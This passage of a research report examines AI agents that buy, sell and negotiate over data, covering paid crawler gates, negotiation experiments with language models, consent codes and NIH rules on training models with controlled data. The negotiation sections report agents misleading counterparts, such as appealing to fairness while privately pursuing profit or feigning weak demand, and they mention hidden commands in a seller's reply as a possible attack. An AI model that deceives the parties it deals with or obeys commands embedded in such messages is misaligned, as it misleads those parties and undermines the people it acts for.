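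Pay Per Use is meant to solve this, but it gives the buyer more control, because the AI company sets the price and reports its own usage. Cloudflare requires complete reports and checks that each reported use matches an enrolled publisher, but that check would not catch uses the buyer left out. Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare is considering letting publishers counter a buyer's price, which would add bargaining to the system.

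Even prices that vary with the work involved are little used. One of x402's schemes lets the buyer authorise a maximum and the seller charge for actual use. Ling and colleagues found 259 listings that offered this scheme, of which 185 came from one address that had never received a payment on Base. The 11 addresses advertising the scheme had earned at most $1,041 between them.

Small payments reduce the risk of buying data unseen. The Gateway's highest price is $100 a request, so the laboratory could not sell its $40,000 table in a single request, but it could sell the record for each of the 400 alloys at $100. If the first five looked wrong, the company would have lost only $500. However, the laboratory would earn only $300 from a company interested in just three alloys.

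Large publishers still negotiate their prices. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's licence with the Journal's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The licence lets OpenAI show articles in answers and use them to improve its products. At one cent a page, News Corp would need 25 billion paid requests to earn $250 million. HarperCollins's licence that year, at $5,000 a title, covered model training for three years. The prices in such deals cover specific uses for a set period, but they are little guide to what a small site could charge, since few small sites have content that an AI company would miss.

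### Crawlers in disguise

A website can charge automated visitors only if it recognises them as automated. Classmethod's *I Tried Returning 402 Payment Required with AWS WAF Monetize* (2026) describes a trial on the Japanese IT company's own website. Three internet addresses were making a combined 870,000 or so requests a day while posing as a 2023 version of the Chrome browser. The operators hesitated to block them because the addresses belonged to a well-known software company.

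They instead set Amazon's gate to return code 402 whenever one of the addresses made more than 100 requests in a minute. The price was one cent in test currency, so no payment would have had any value. The gate returned the code as intended, but Classmethod did not measure whether the crawler slowed down, and it warns that a 402 reply may not stop the requests. The trial therefore gives no evidence that a disguised crawler would pay. At a real price of one cent per request, this crawler would have owed about $8,700 a day, so its operator would have had good reason to disguise it better.

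Stricter detection also flags some people as bots. Classmethod notes that a 402 reply effectively blocks them, since almost no ordinary reader can pay in cryptocurrency.

Creative Strategies' *The Web Was Not Built for Agents* argues that charging verified and unverified bots different prices, as Amazon's gate allows, gives AI companies a reason to identify their agents. This incentive depends on how often the gate detects disguised bots. Suppose verified crawlers pay one cent per visit, and disguised ones pay five cents when the gate detects them and nothing when it doesn't. Identifying a crawler is then cheaper on average only if the gate detects more than 20% of disguised visits.

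### Visibility and the power of the gates

A site that charges may also disappear from the answers AI systems give. Conroy says Cloudflare's customers must choose between being hard to find and giving their work away for little in return. He cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study, which found that people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time and a link inside the summary 1% of the time. If a mention brings so few readers, a publisher that relies on advertising loses little by charging. But it may not earn much either if the AI system can use a free article on the same subject.

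The laboratory has more to lose, because the alloy company's agent found the laboratory's data through a conference abstract. The laboratory would do better to keep its abstracts and dataset descriptions free and charge only for the measurements. Amazon's gate and the Monetization Gateway allow this, but pay per crawl launched with one price for the whole site.

Companies that control automated access to websites gain influence over both the sites and the AI agents that visit them. Cloudflare says more than 20% of the web sits behind its network, so its default settings determine what many agents can read. It also keeps the list of verified bots, runs the billing for pay per crawl and Pay Per Use, and sells its own AI service through the Gateway. Amazon also has a conflict of interest, since it builds AI assistants while selling the firewall that determines what other companies' assistants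 must pay. Creative Strategies argues that Amazon usually tries to become an intermediary that customers find hard to leave.

The open protocol makes it easier to switch between the two companies' gates. An x402 buyer can pay at either one, the money goes directly to the seller's wallet, and AWS takes no fee from it. But both companies currently rely on Coinbase to process the payments, and Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on Base. A laboratory could therefore switch gates and still depend on the same payment service.

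## How well language model agents bargain

Most experiments on bargaining by language models involve ordinary goods, so we can only infer how their results apply to data. A model that haggles over a shipment of parts doesn't have to judge measurements it hasn't seen, or decide how much an embargo is worth. But some of its mistakes, such as accepting a loss or giving way to a friendly message, could happen in any deal. A few experiments with people involve personal data, but the agents in them follow formulas and are not language models.

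### A wholesale contract with one secret

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations between language models over a wholesale contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller thinks each is equally likely. The prompts explain how to calculate profits but do not suggest a strategy.

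The best order is 80 units when demand is strong and 40 when it is weak, which gives the two sides about $2,160 or $960 to divide. The agents exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything without a deal. As in the alloy case, the buyer knows better than the seller what the goods are worth to it, but their quality is not in doubt.

The researchers compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs correctly after each offer. Players in this equilibrium would need 1.25 rounds on average.

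In the main test, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. They reached a deal in 98.9% of these and achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible gain, but took an average of 2.98 rounds. The companies have since released newer versions of several of these models.

To measure the cost of delay, the researchers multiplied each side's profit by a discount factor once for every round after the first. A deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value with a factor of 0.9, but only 16% with a factor of 0.4. Depending on the factors, delay cost the agents 21–34% of the possible gain, and other losses brought the total shortfall to 25–39%.

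These losses depend heavily on factors the researchers chose. A round between two models takes seconds, so the alloy company would lose little by waiting, unless a person had to approve every offer. When the researchers removed discounting from the instructions, the agents took longer to agree (4.02 rounds instead of 3.39) but made about equally good deals.

### Why the rate of deals misleads

An agent can close every deal by accepting whatever it is offered. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, therefore measured how much of the gain each agent kept. They tested 13 models against a fixed-rule program whose secret limit they knew, so they could tell a poor bargainer from one that had met a tough opponent.

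Each model bargained over price in the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. The last column below applies each model's average share of the gain to the alloy purchase, where the laboratory needs at least $20,000 and the company would pay up to $60,000.

| Bargainer | Deals made when one was possible | Share of the gain when it made a deal | Equivalent price for the alloy company |
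|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | $32,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | $35,600 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | $39,100 |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | $44,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | $45,500 |

Doubao made the most deals of any model, but its principal would have paid about $7,000 more for the alloy data than Claude's would. The simple rule, which moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer, did better than GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model included for comparison.

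Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models, earned 76% of what a strategy designed around its opponent's rules would have earned. The opponent was a program that played in six styles but could not learn or change its approach as another language model might, so the models' scores may not predict how they would do against each other.

### Breaking a limit and miscalculating one

Zhang and colleagues gave each agent its limit as a number. Seven of the 13 models never committed a serious violation, such as offering more than their limit or making an invalid move. The worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 2.1% of negotiations. In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides. Only Qwen3.6-Plus made a deal in any of these, once in 600 attempts.

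GPT-4o-mini also had a perfect record on this test. In a second test, agents had to use the resale value, delivery costs and overheads to work out for themselves whether a price was profitable. GPT-4o-mini lost money on about a third of its deals and walked away from two thirds of the negotiations. Overall, it missed 80% of the available profit, compared with 50% for the best simple rule and 29% for Claude Opus 4.6.

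The wholesale test produced the same kind of error. Agents had instructions to reject any deal with an expected loss, but they accepted 138 such deals, or 6.5%. In 109 of them the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods, and in the rest the seller charged less than its costs. Such deals ended 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's. Neither is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem before it answers. The three most capable models had no such deals.

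GPT-4o-mini seems able to obey a limit but not to calculate one reliably. Buying data is more like calculating a limit, because the company's maximum depends on how much testing the measurements would save. The company should probably calculate the $60,000 in advance and give its agent the number. Newer models make this error less often, but a company may still be tempted to use a small, cheap model for an agent that buys hundreds of datasets.

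An agent can follow its instructions to stay within a spending limit and still overpay, for example by paying $59,000 for data it could have got for $32,000.

### When one side has the better agent

In Anthropic's Project Deal, more capable agents got better prices. The wholesale experiments found the same among models from one company. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer kept 35% of the gain. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, the buyer kept 52%. At those shares, the alloy data would sell for about $46,000 in the first case and $39,000 in the second. As a seller, GPT-5.2 got more partly by holding out longer.

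Capability predicted bargaining results less well when the models came from different companies. The researchers had three leading models negotiate against each other, with each model playing both roles. This table combines those results with the results of tests in which each model negotiated against a copy of itself.

| Seller | Buyer's share: GPT-5.2 | Buyer's share: Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer's share: Qwen3-Max |
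|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Qwen3-Max got the largest buyer's share from every seller. The paper nevertheless describes Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest in matches between models from different companies, where it averaged a 67% share as a buyer. Gemini's average was higher than Qwen's because it included purchases from Qwen, by far the weakest seller, while Qwen's average excluded purchases from its own copy.

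The choice of agent therefore depends on the role. Qwen3-Max would have suited the alloy company better than the university. Facing a Gemini buyer, a laboratory using Qwen would get about $28,000 for its data, compared with $38,000 using GPT-5.2. The experiments don't explain these differences, and a new version of any model could change them.

The instructions affected the results more than the choice of model did. In the matches between companies, buyers kept 81% of the gain when the prompt made the seller much less patient, and 46% when it made the buyer less patient. Both agents knew how patient each side was, though a company with an urgent project would normally try to hide its impatience. When waiting cost the buyer little, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if their instructions exaggerated that cost, so appearing patient was not always best.

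According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 286 people wrote prompts for the 182,812 negotiations in the large competition mentioned earlier, and prompt strategy was a central influence on the outcomes. A university with an ordinary model and good instructions might do better than a company with an expensive model and careless ones.

### Friendly messages, bluffs and leaks

In Zhang and colleagues' test, a program chose a price and a language model then wrote a message to go with it. The message's tone truthfully reflected how tough the program was in some negotiations and revealed little in others. Because the tone could not change the price, a sensible agent should have done at least as well when the tone was informative as when it was not.

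All 13 models did worse, losing between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points of the gain. For nine of them, the loss was too large to put down to chance. On the alloy data, 6.3 points would be worth about $2,500. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models concede too much in response to warmth and react badly to pressure.

The loss shrank when the agents bargained over products from Amazon and could see each product's usual price range. All eleven models were less affected by tone in this version, probably because they had a market price to refer to. The alloy company would have no such price for a laboratory's corrosion measurements, so its agent may be more susceptible to charm than an agent buying headphones.

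The test varied only the tone and stance of the messages, so it gives little evidence about more aggressive manipulation, such as a seller that invents a rival bidder or hides commands to the buyer's agent in its reply.

Agents also mislead each other without being told to. In the wholesale negotiations, another language model compared the agents' messages with their private reasoning and found cases where an agent appealed to fairness while planning for its own profit. Google's models did this about 9 percentage points less often as buyers than as sellers, while Alibaba's did it more often as buyers, by about the same amount. Buyers with strong demand also acted like buyers with weak demand in about 14% of their turns. A laboratory therefore shouldn't lower its price just because an agent says its budget is small or an offer is fair.

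A buyer's opening offer can reveal its demand. Buyers that made the first offer asked for 78 units on average when demand was strong and 42 when it was weak, so the seller could easily tell whether demand was strong or weak. In equilibrium, buyers also reveal their demand when they open, so this was not a mistake. But a company that immediately asks for all 400 alloys, with exclusive rights for ten years, similarly reveals something about what it would pay.

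A leaked limit helps some opponents much more than others. Zhang and colleagues told some agents the program's secret limit, how urgently it needed a deal and how tough it was. Claude Opus 4.7 then earned as much as the reference strategy or slightly more. GPT-4o-mini barely improved, because it mainly had trouble acting on what it knew. Giving agents accurate probabilities instead of the facts helped much less, and closed only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap with the reference strategy. If the laboratory's agent revealed that it would accept $20,000, it would lose the most money to a capable buyer.

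### Agents that bargain over people's data

Researchers tested negotiation agents with people's own data before language models could negotiate. *An Automated Negotiation Agent for Permission Management* (Baarslag, Alan and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory study with 66 university students. Participants installed an app that offered them money for access to the contacts, messages, apps, photos and browsing history on their own phones. The researchers told them that anything they shared would appear on a public website.

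In each of eight rounds, participants chose which kinds of data to share and asked the service for a quote in points, with 100 points worth £1. Each quote cost 10 points, so the agent had to decide which combinations were worth asking about.

Suppose a user would want 25 points to make up for sharing three kinds of data, and the service might pay anything from 40 to 60. Her net gain would be between 15 and 35, or 25 on average. If her best offer so far is worth 15, a new quote would bring an average improvement of 10, which just covers its cost. If she already has an offer worth 20, the average improvement falls to about 5.6, so she should not ask. In general, the agent calculates the break-even value z for each combination from

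average of max(y − z, 0) = cost of a quote,

where y is the uncertain net gain. It asks about the combination with the highest z first, and stops when an offer it already has is worth more than any remaining z.

The agent estimated how much users valued privacy by sorting them into three types, based on how freely they shared data, and learning each type's preferences from earlier participants' choices. It then negotiated in the background and presented the result as the app's default settings. Half the participants got these settings and the other half got random ones. The participants did not know that an agent was involved.

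From the second round on, participants changed the agent's settings less often than random settings, and rated the agent's as more suitable, with a median score of 5 against 2. But with the agent they reported about the same workload, took about as long, and asked for slightly more quotes, 223 in total against 194. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that people might check less if they knew about the agent and had learned to trust it.

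In their later study, in which people shared data more often when they could negotiate, Filipczuk and colleagues also compared two ways of learning preferences. An agent that sorted people into types was more accurate overall. One that learned only from the individual started worse but had overtaken it by the end of the eight rounds. A personal agent may therefore need several deals before it represents its owner well, and someone who sells their medical records once would not provide them.

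### Bargaining with a company's agent

In *Sharing Personal Data via Incentive-based Negotiation*, Kuru, Aydogan and colleagues (2025) had an agent negotiate for a telephone company with sixty people playing its customers. The company wanted data such as their location, call log and occupation, and offered packages of minutes, texts and mobile data in return. The two sides also negotiated how long the company could use the data and whether it could pass it on.

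Each person took part in two sessions. In one they could only accept or reject the company's offers, and in the other they could make counter-offers. Half the participants did the accept-or-reject session first, and the rest did it second.

| Result | Accept or reject | Counter-offers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions ending in a deal | 49 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Average value to the person, out of 100 | 38.6 | 48.1 |
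| Average number of rounds | 27.9 | 13.2 |

People did better when they could make counter-offers, and the company's average result hardly changed. Sessions took about a fifth longer because writing an offer took more time than refusing one. The benefit went mostly to people who cared about privacy, while those who were unconcerned did about equally well either way.

The people in this study negotiated for themselves. Kuru and colleagues propose that an agent could do it for them. As support, they report that their formula for people's preferences had a correlation above 0.8 with the ratings people gave to offers in 73% of sessions. But they didn't test such an agent, and the formula has a weakness that an opposing agent could exploit.

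The formula multiplies two scores for each kind of data, one for secrecy and one for risk, both between 0 and 1. People can also give a higher risk score to a combination. If someone rates location at 0.6 for secrecy and 0.5 for risk, sharing it counts as a privacy loss of 0.30. If they rate the risk of location and occupation together at 0.9, because the pair could reveal their employer, the loss rises to at least 0.54.

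The formula scores a whole bundle by the highest of these figures, not their sum. Once someone has agreed to share their location and occupation, the company could add their age, call times and e-mail address without raising the score, as long as no item or listed combination scores above 0.54. An agent that relied on the formula would give away the extra data for nothing.

### What these studies leave out about persuasion

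The company's agent in Kuru and colleagues' study sent only offers, and the service in the 2017 study sent only quotes, so neither could argue its case. A language model asking for someone's medical records could answer their objections, appeal to their sympathy for other patients, and try a new argument after each refusal. None of these experiments measured how many people would agree to share data under such pressure, or how many would regret it.

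An opening proposal can influence people even without arguments. In the 2017 study, participants whose settings were preset at random would have left about half of them unchanged if the defaults had no effect, but they kept around 60%. One participant assumed that photos must be worth more because the app had already ticked them. Others said they forgot to change a setting before accepting. If the drug company's agent filled in a consent form for a patient to approve, its choice of defaults could get it more data, whether or not the law treated the result as valid consent.

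People in the Delft study also had an advantage that most patients would not, because they had rated how secret and risky each kind of data was before negotiating. Someone who first thinks about these questions while a fluent agent is waiting for an answer may be much easier to persuade.

### Limits, approval and structured offers

The evidence for hard limits outside the model is mostly indirect. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends that firms using weaker models have software check each contract for a loss, and considers lighter monitoring enough for stronger models. The researchers deliberately left such checks out of their experiments, but a correct check would have caught all 138 losing deals. Software could calculate profit exactly in the wholesale game, but for a dataset the calculation would depend on someone's estimate of the data's value. The same paper cites a study by Chen and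 Huang in which language models acting as suppliers needed an externally set minimum profit to bargain stably.

A limit of this kind is easy to add, and it would work even if a message had completely misled the agent. But the company would have to set it close to the price it expected to pay, because a $60,000 limit would not prevent most of the overpayment in Zhang and colleagues' results.

Researchers have tested human approval of an agent's choices, though not as a defence against a hostile agent. In a study by Baarslag and colleagues, participants could override every setting, and they did so often enough that the agent saved them no work. They also accepted some random settings. A person who has to approve a deal would probably do better to write down acceptable terms before seeing the agent's proposal.

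Structured offers have had the most direct test with language models. Researchers repeated the main wholesale experiment with numbers only and no messages. The deal rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the agents achieved 92.8% of the possible gain instead of 95.4%. The differences between companies' models mostly remained, so they did not come from persuasive messages alone. Removing messages also changed how buyers and sellers divided the money. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51%, while two of Google's models did better as sellers.

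These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that agents did better when messages revealed less. But in that test the two sides were dividing a fixed sum, so agents had little to gain from conversation. In the wholesale game the two sides also had to find the right quantity, and talking may have helped them do so.

In a data deal, the two sides have even more to learn about each other's priorities. For example, the laboratory may care about an embargo that the company could easily accept. The two sides could let their agents explore the terms in free text, then restrict them to structured offers once only the price is left to settle. Nobody appears to have tested that combination.

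## Access to research data and experimental results

A drug company that wants patients' genetic data from a public research archive would gain little from a better negotiating agent. The archive's reviewers check whether the proposed research fits what the patients agreed to and whether the applicant can be held accountable for the data, and they do not bargain over price.

A data access committee makes this decision. These committees mostly handle data about people, so the university would probably not need one to release its alloy measurements.

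### How a committee releases data

In the US, the National Institutes of Health set common rules for archives that it supports and whose requests federal employees review. NIH (2025) phased them in between September 2025 and February 2026, and NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) gives the details. For the drug company, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Application. A senior scientist at the company describes the research objectives, the study design, the analysis plan and how the work fits the limits on the data. The applicant must be a permanent employee at about the level of a professor. This excludes doctoral students, and it also excludes an AI agent.
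2. Identity and institution. The scientist applies from a company e-mail address, because the archive must reject a Gmail one. A signing official with the power to bind the company confirms that the scientist works there. One person cannot fill both roles.
3. Review. An NIH data access committee compares the proposed research with the limits on the dataset.
4. Agreement. The scientist and the signing official both sign. They promise not to identify the patients, sell the data or pass it to anyone the request does not name, and to report any leak within 24 hours.
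5. Access. Approval lasts at most 12 months. To renew it, the company reports its progress, publications and any patents or other intellectual property that came from the data. When the project closes, it destroys its copies.

An agent could draft most of the application, but a person has to submit it. If the drug company works with a university, a senior scientist there normally has to submit a separate request with exactly the same title and description.

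According to *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records*, some data holders give researchers an extract made for their study, while others only let them analyse the records in a secure environment, without taking a copy away.

Requesters have some room to negotiate, mostly over their own plans. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, a guide to its main archive of genetic studies, explains that a committee can ask for a revision of an unclear request, and that a rejected applicant can revise the project and resubmit. The drug company might get its data by dropping one research question, but not by offering more money. Archives may negotiate the wording of some agreements, as long as the result is consistent with NIH's standard terms.

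### Waiting times and approval rates

*Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* provides rare measurements of data access from the requester's side. The researchers asked 15 sources for 86 clinical trial datasets and obtained 76 (88%) without paying fees. They received 30 openly available datasets the same day, but datasets under controlled access took nearly nine months to a year to arrive.

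The 88% covers both open and controlled datasets, so it is not a committee approval rate. The researchers thought their affiliation with a reputable university had helped them, so an unknown company might do worse.

Data holders often quote shorter times. A malaria archive described in *Parasitological efficacy of sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine and amodiaquine for seasonal malaria chemoprevention in Africa* typically answers within eight weeks. But the UK review warns that "access time" often means the time to approval. Ethics approvals and training can add considerable delays before a researcher sees any data.

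Much of the work of getting access to the controlled trial datasets was filling in several forms, followed by long negotiations between legal departments over the data sharing agreement. An agent could help with the forms and perhaps compare draft contracts. A standard agreement that both institutions had already accepted would probably save more time than either.

### Codes for permitted uses

A committee mainly has to decide whether the proposed research falls within the patients' consent. The Data Use Ontology (DUO) provides codes for describing both, so that a program can compare them. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which develops standards for sharing genetic data, unanimously approved DUO in 2019, according to *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*.

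DUO has a much smaller vocabulary than general usage policy languages such as ODRL. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH’s existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, count 18 terms. Five of them are permissions:

- no restrictions (NRES)
- general research use (GRU)
- health, medical or biomedical research (HMB)
- research on a specific disease (DS), which a second code identifies
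- research on population origins and ancestry (POA)

The other 13 are modifiers, which add conditions such as non-profit use only or approval from an ethics board.

The terms form a hierarchy. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* gives the example of health research, which DUO classes as a kind of general research. A request matches if its purpose is the same as the permitted one or lies below it:

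| Patients agreed to | Request is for | Match |
|---|---|---|
| General research | Health research | Yes |
| Health research | General research | No |
| Diabetes research | Type 2 diabetes research | Yes |
| Diabetes research | Health research | No |

Suppose a hospital's patients agreed to let non-profit organisations use their blood results for diabetes research. The hospital labels the results DS (disease-specific research), with the code for diabetes, and adds the non-profit modifier. A drug company then asks to use them for research on type 2 diabetes. The program that checks requests accepts the purpose, because a standard list of diseases classes type 2 diabetes as a form of diabetes. But it rejects the request because the company declared a commercial use and the modifier allows only non-profit use. A university with the same research plan would pass both checks.

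### How well automated decisions match a committee's

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to compare research proposals with the limits on a dataset's use. *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) reports a test on selected datasets from the institute's collection. The researchers expressed 118 of 123 data use limits (96%) and all 52 research proposals in the standard terms of the Data Use Ontology. DUOS then reached the same decision as the data access committee in every case.

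The result is encouraging, but the test was small. If it compared one decision for each of the 52 proposals, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 6%. A demanding test also needs plenty of requests that the committee turned down, because a program that approved everything would usually agree with a committee that rarely refused.

Since there were no disagreements to explain, the most useful evidence about what goes wrong comes from limits on data use that do not fit the codes. Lawson and colleagues tried to translate the limits on 3,575 groups of participants in dbGaP, NIH's archive, into the codes. They fully translated 93% and partly translated another 3%. "Brain health and disease" was only partly translated because the list of diseases has a code for brain disease but none for brain health.

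A further 112 limits did not fit at all. Of these, 41 named an area of research, such as ageing or aspirin, instead of a disease. A loose group of disorders, such as addictive disorders, was named in 40, and 16 named a condition or bodily feature, such as preterm birth. Lawson and colleagues report no plans to extend DUO for these cases. Many of the limits come from old consent forms that did not anticipate wide sharing, and some contain logical contradictions.

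Translating the limits into codes also takes time, and a mistake would affect every later decision. GA4GH reports that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genetics centre, had coded nearly 300 cancer datasets, a third of its archive. The rest would take longer to code because staff had typed the limits as free text, which someone has to read carefully. If that person codes "diabetes research" as "health research", DUOS will consistently release the data for heart studies.

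It is also unclear who has the right to make the translation, since the patients signed the original wording. Lawson and colleagues suggest putting the codes into consent forms from the start, so that nobody has to reinterpret a signed form.

DUOS follows fixed rules, so its record doesn't show how well a language model would do if it read the consent form and made the decision itself. A language model might be more useful for suggesting codes for free text, which a person would then check. The 112 limits that did not fit the codes would make a good test, because the right answer is often that no code fits, and a model that tries to be helpful may pick one anyway.

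NIH has also piloted DUOS, under a working group that includes members of one of its data access committees. There appear to be no published figures on how often the system's output matched the decisions of NIH's committees. Lawson and colleagues, who describe the pilot, planned to automate decisions gradually, starting with datasets open to general research, where a wrong approval would do the least damage.

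Committee members seem to value software more for record keeping than for speed. In the survey *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, 86% saw better record keeping as a benefit of using software, while 63% expected it to save time. DUOS would not remove the longest delays if lawyers still had to negotiate each agreement.

### Passports for researchers

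A system has to check a researcher's identity and role before it checks whether the proposed research fits the data's permitted uses. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* separated these two steps in 2018 and proposed a digital card for the first, so that several archives could rely on one check instead of each repeating it.

GA4GH's Researcher Passport develops the same idea. It is a collection of signed digital statements about one person, for example from a university that employs her or a committee that has given her access to a dataset. ELIXIR, a European network for biological data, has presented a complete request process that uses passports to check the requester and DUO to check the purpose of the request.

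A scientist who sent an agent to collect data would need a passport, which describes a person, and the credential IDSA proposed for data spaces, which describes an agent and the organisation behind it. She would also need some proof that she had delegated the task to the agent. The passport and the credential would not prove that her stated purpose was genuine.

### Controlled data and AI models

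Even after approval, the drug company's agent may not be allowed to read the data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats entering controlled data into a public AI tool, including through a prompt, as a breach of the agreement. An agent built on a publicly available chatbot could therefore help write the request but could not analyse the data. For that, the company would need a model running in an environment covered by its agreement.

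NIH also addresses whether a model trained on data counts as a copy of it, which the alloy laboratory's usage policy left open. The agency treats generative models trained on controlled data, including their parameters, as derivatives of the data, because they may reveal the data they were trained on. If NIH has approved the use, the company may train such a model but may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. The company must delete the model when the project closes.

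This rule greatly reduces the data's value to a company that wants to sell a model. The company can keep using the model by renewing the project each year, but it cannot put the model in a product. The rule matters much less to a company that only wants to find a drug target, because the company can delete the model and keep the finding.

NIH described these rules as temporary. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for ways to prevent leaks without discouraging innovation, with replies due that July. NIH appears not to have published the promised guidance since. In December, the Federal Register (2025) carried a broader draft policy on controlled data, which also seems unfinished. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) responded by urging NIH to support AI development inside controlled environments.

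Under the European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in 2025, each EU country sets up a public body that decides whether to issue permits for reusing health data. Most of the rules on reusing data apply from March 2029. The body normally has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more. If it grants a permit, a hospital generally has to supply the data, so a drug company would have no reason to bargain with the hospital over whether to share it.

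Scientific research under these permits can include training and testing AI systems, but users may take only anonymous results out of the secure environment. Whether a trained model is anonymous depends on whether someone could extract patients' data from it. Each model would have to be tested for this, and a company cannot be sure when it applies for a permit that its model will pass.

### Credit, embargoes and returned analyses

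Scientists often trade unpublished results for something other than money. In return for its data, a laboratory might ask an alloy company for credit, an embargo, or a copy of the company's analysis.

DUO has modifiers for some of these terms. One requires requesters to collaborate with the original investigators, another bars them from publishing before a certain date, and a third requires them to return results to the archive. A program can check that both sides accepted the collaboration code, but the code doesn't specify what the collaboration involves or the order of authors.

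Co-authorship is especially hard for an agent to promise. Under the widely used rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept responsibility for it. Supplying a file is not enough. The company's agent could offer the laboratory's scientist a real part in the analysis, which would also help the company because she knows which readings to distrust. But it could not guarantee that she would qualify as an author, and under the same rules the agent could not be an author itself.

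A returned analysis can take one side little extra work to provide and be valuable to the other. The alloy company may be building a model of corrosion rates anyway, and a copy could save the laboratory weeks of a researcher's time. The laboratory could then accept a lower price, as with the one-year embargo in the first alloy example, and both sides would still gain more.

An embargo on experimental results stops a company from publishing them, but the company can start using them to design an alloy the day it receives them. A laboratory that fears losing the discovery as well as the first paper also has to restrict how the company may use the results.

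### The enzyme dispute

A dispute in September 2026 concerned unpublished results that a scientist had shared with an AI system without negotiating. On 23 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a repeating DNA pattern beside the enzyme's gene. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes.

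According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new examples of the enzyme. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent then noticed the pattern. Anthropic has not yet shown what the system does and had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal when the dispute began.

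Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. For the last three, he had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. He said in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

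Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no published work describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and it claimed credit only for discovering the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group also found the pattern, more than a year earlier.

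The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times' reporting, says that Mestre's group had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found on its own. Both accounts could be true, since two groups looking for unusual enzymes in the same data could well notice the same pattern. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of copying, and NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used the unpublished work.

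Anthropic could help show whether Claude found the pattern independently by repeating the search with a version whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his findings. If that version often found the pattern, independent discovery would be more plausible. If it never did while the newer model often did, Mestre's concern would look stronger, although the newer model might be better at biology. Anthropic would also have to release the exact prompts, because a detailed prompt could have guided the agents to the answer. The Irish Times says Anthropic's report left the prompts out.

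### Terms that could have settled it

The two sides disagree about who found the pattern first and whether one discovery drew on the other. Different terms would have helped with each question.

Mestre's group could have shown when it knew about the pattern by depositing a dated, sealed copy of the manuscript with a neutral archive, or by publishing the file's fingerprint, the kind of short code that secure enclaves use to identify programs. Either would prove that the manuscript existed on that date without revealing its contents. The group would not have needed Anthropic's agreement, but the proof would not show whether Claude had learned from the manuscript.

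The obvious term to address the second question is a ban on training. Under AI companies' terms, whether they may train on conversations depends on the type of account. Anthropic already says that it did not train Claude on such material. A written ban would have given Mestre a legal claim if that statement were false, but no way to find out whether it was. For that, he would also have needed the right to have an independent auditor examine the training data and the records of who had opened his conversations.

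An AI company that does its own research competes with the scientists it supplies. A laboratory could ask the company to keep its research staff away from customers' files, and to give an auditor the prompts and search logs whenever it announces a result that overlaps with a customer's unpublished work. The two could also agree in advance that if the auditor found that the company had used the laboratory's results, the laboratory's scientist would get co-authorship or a correction, and that otherwise each side could publish separately and cite the other.

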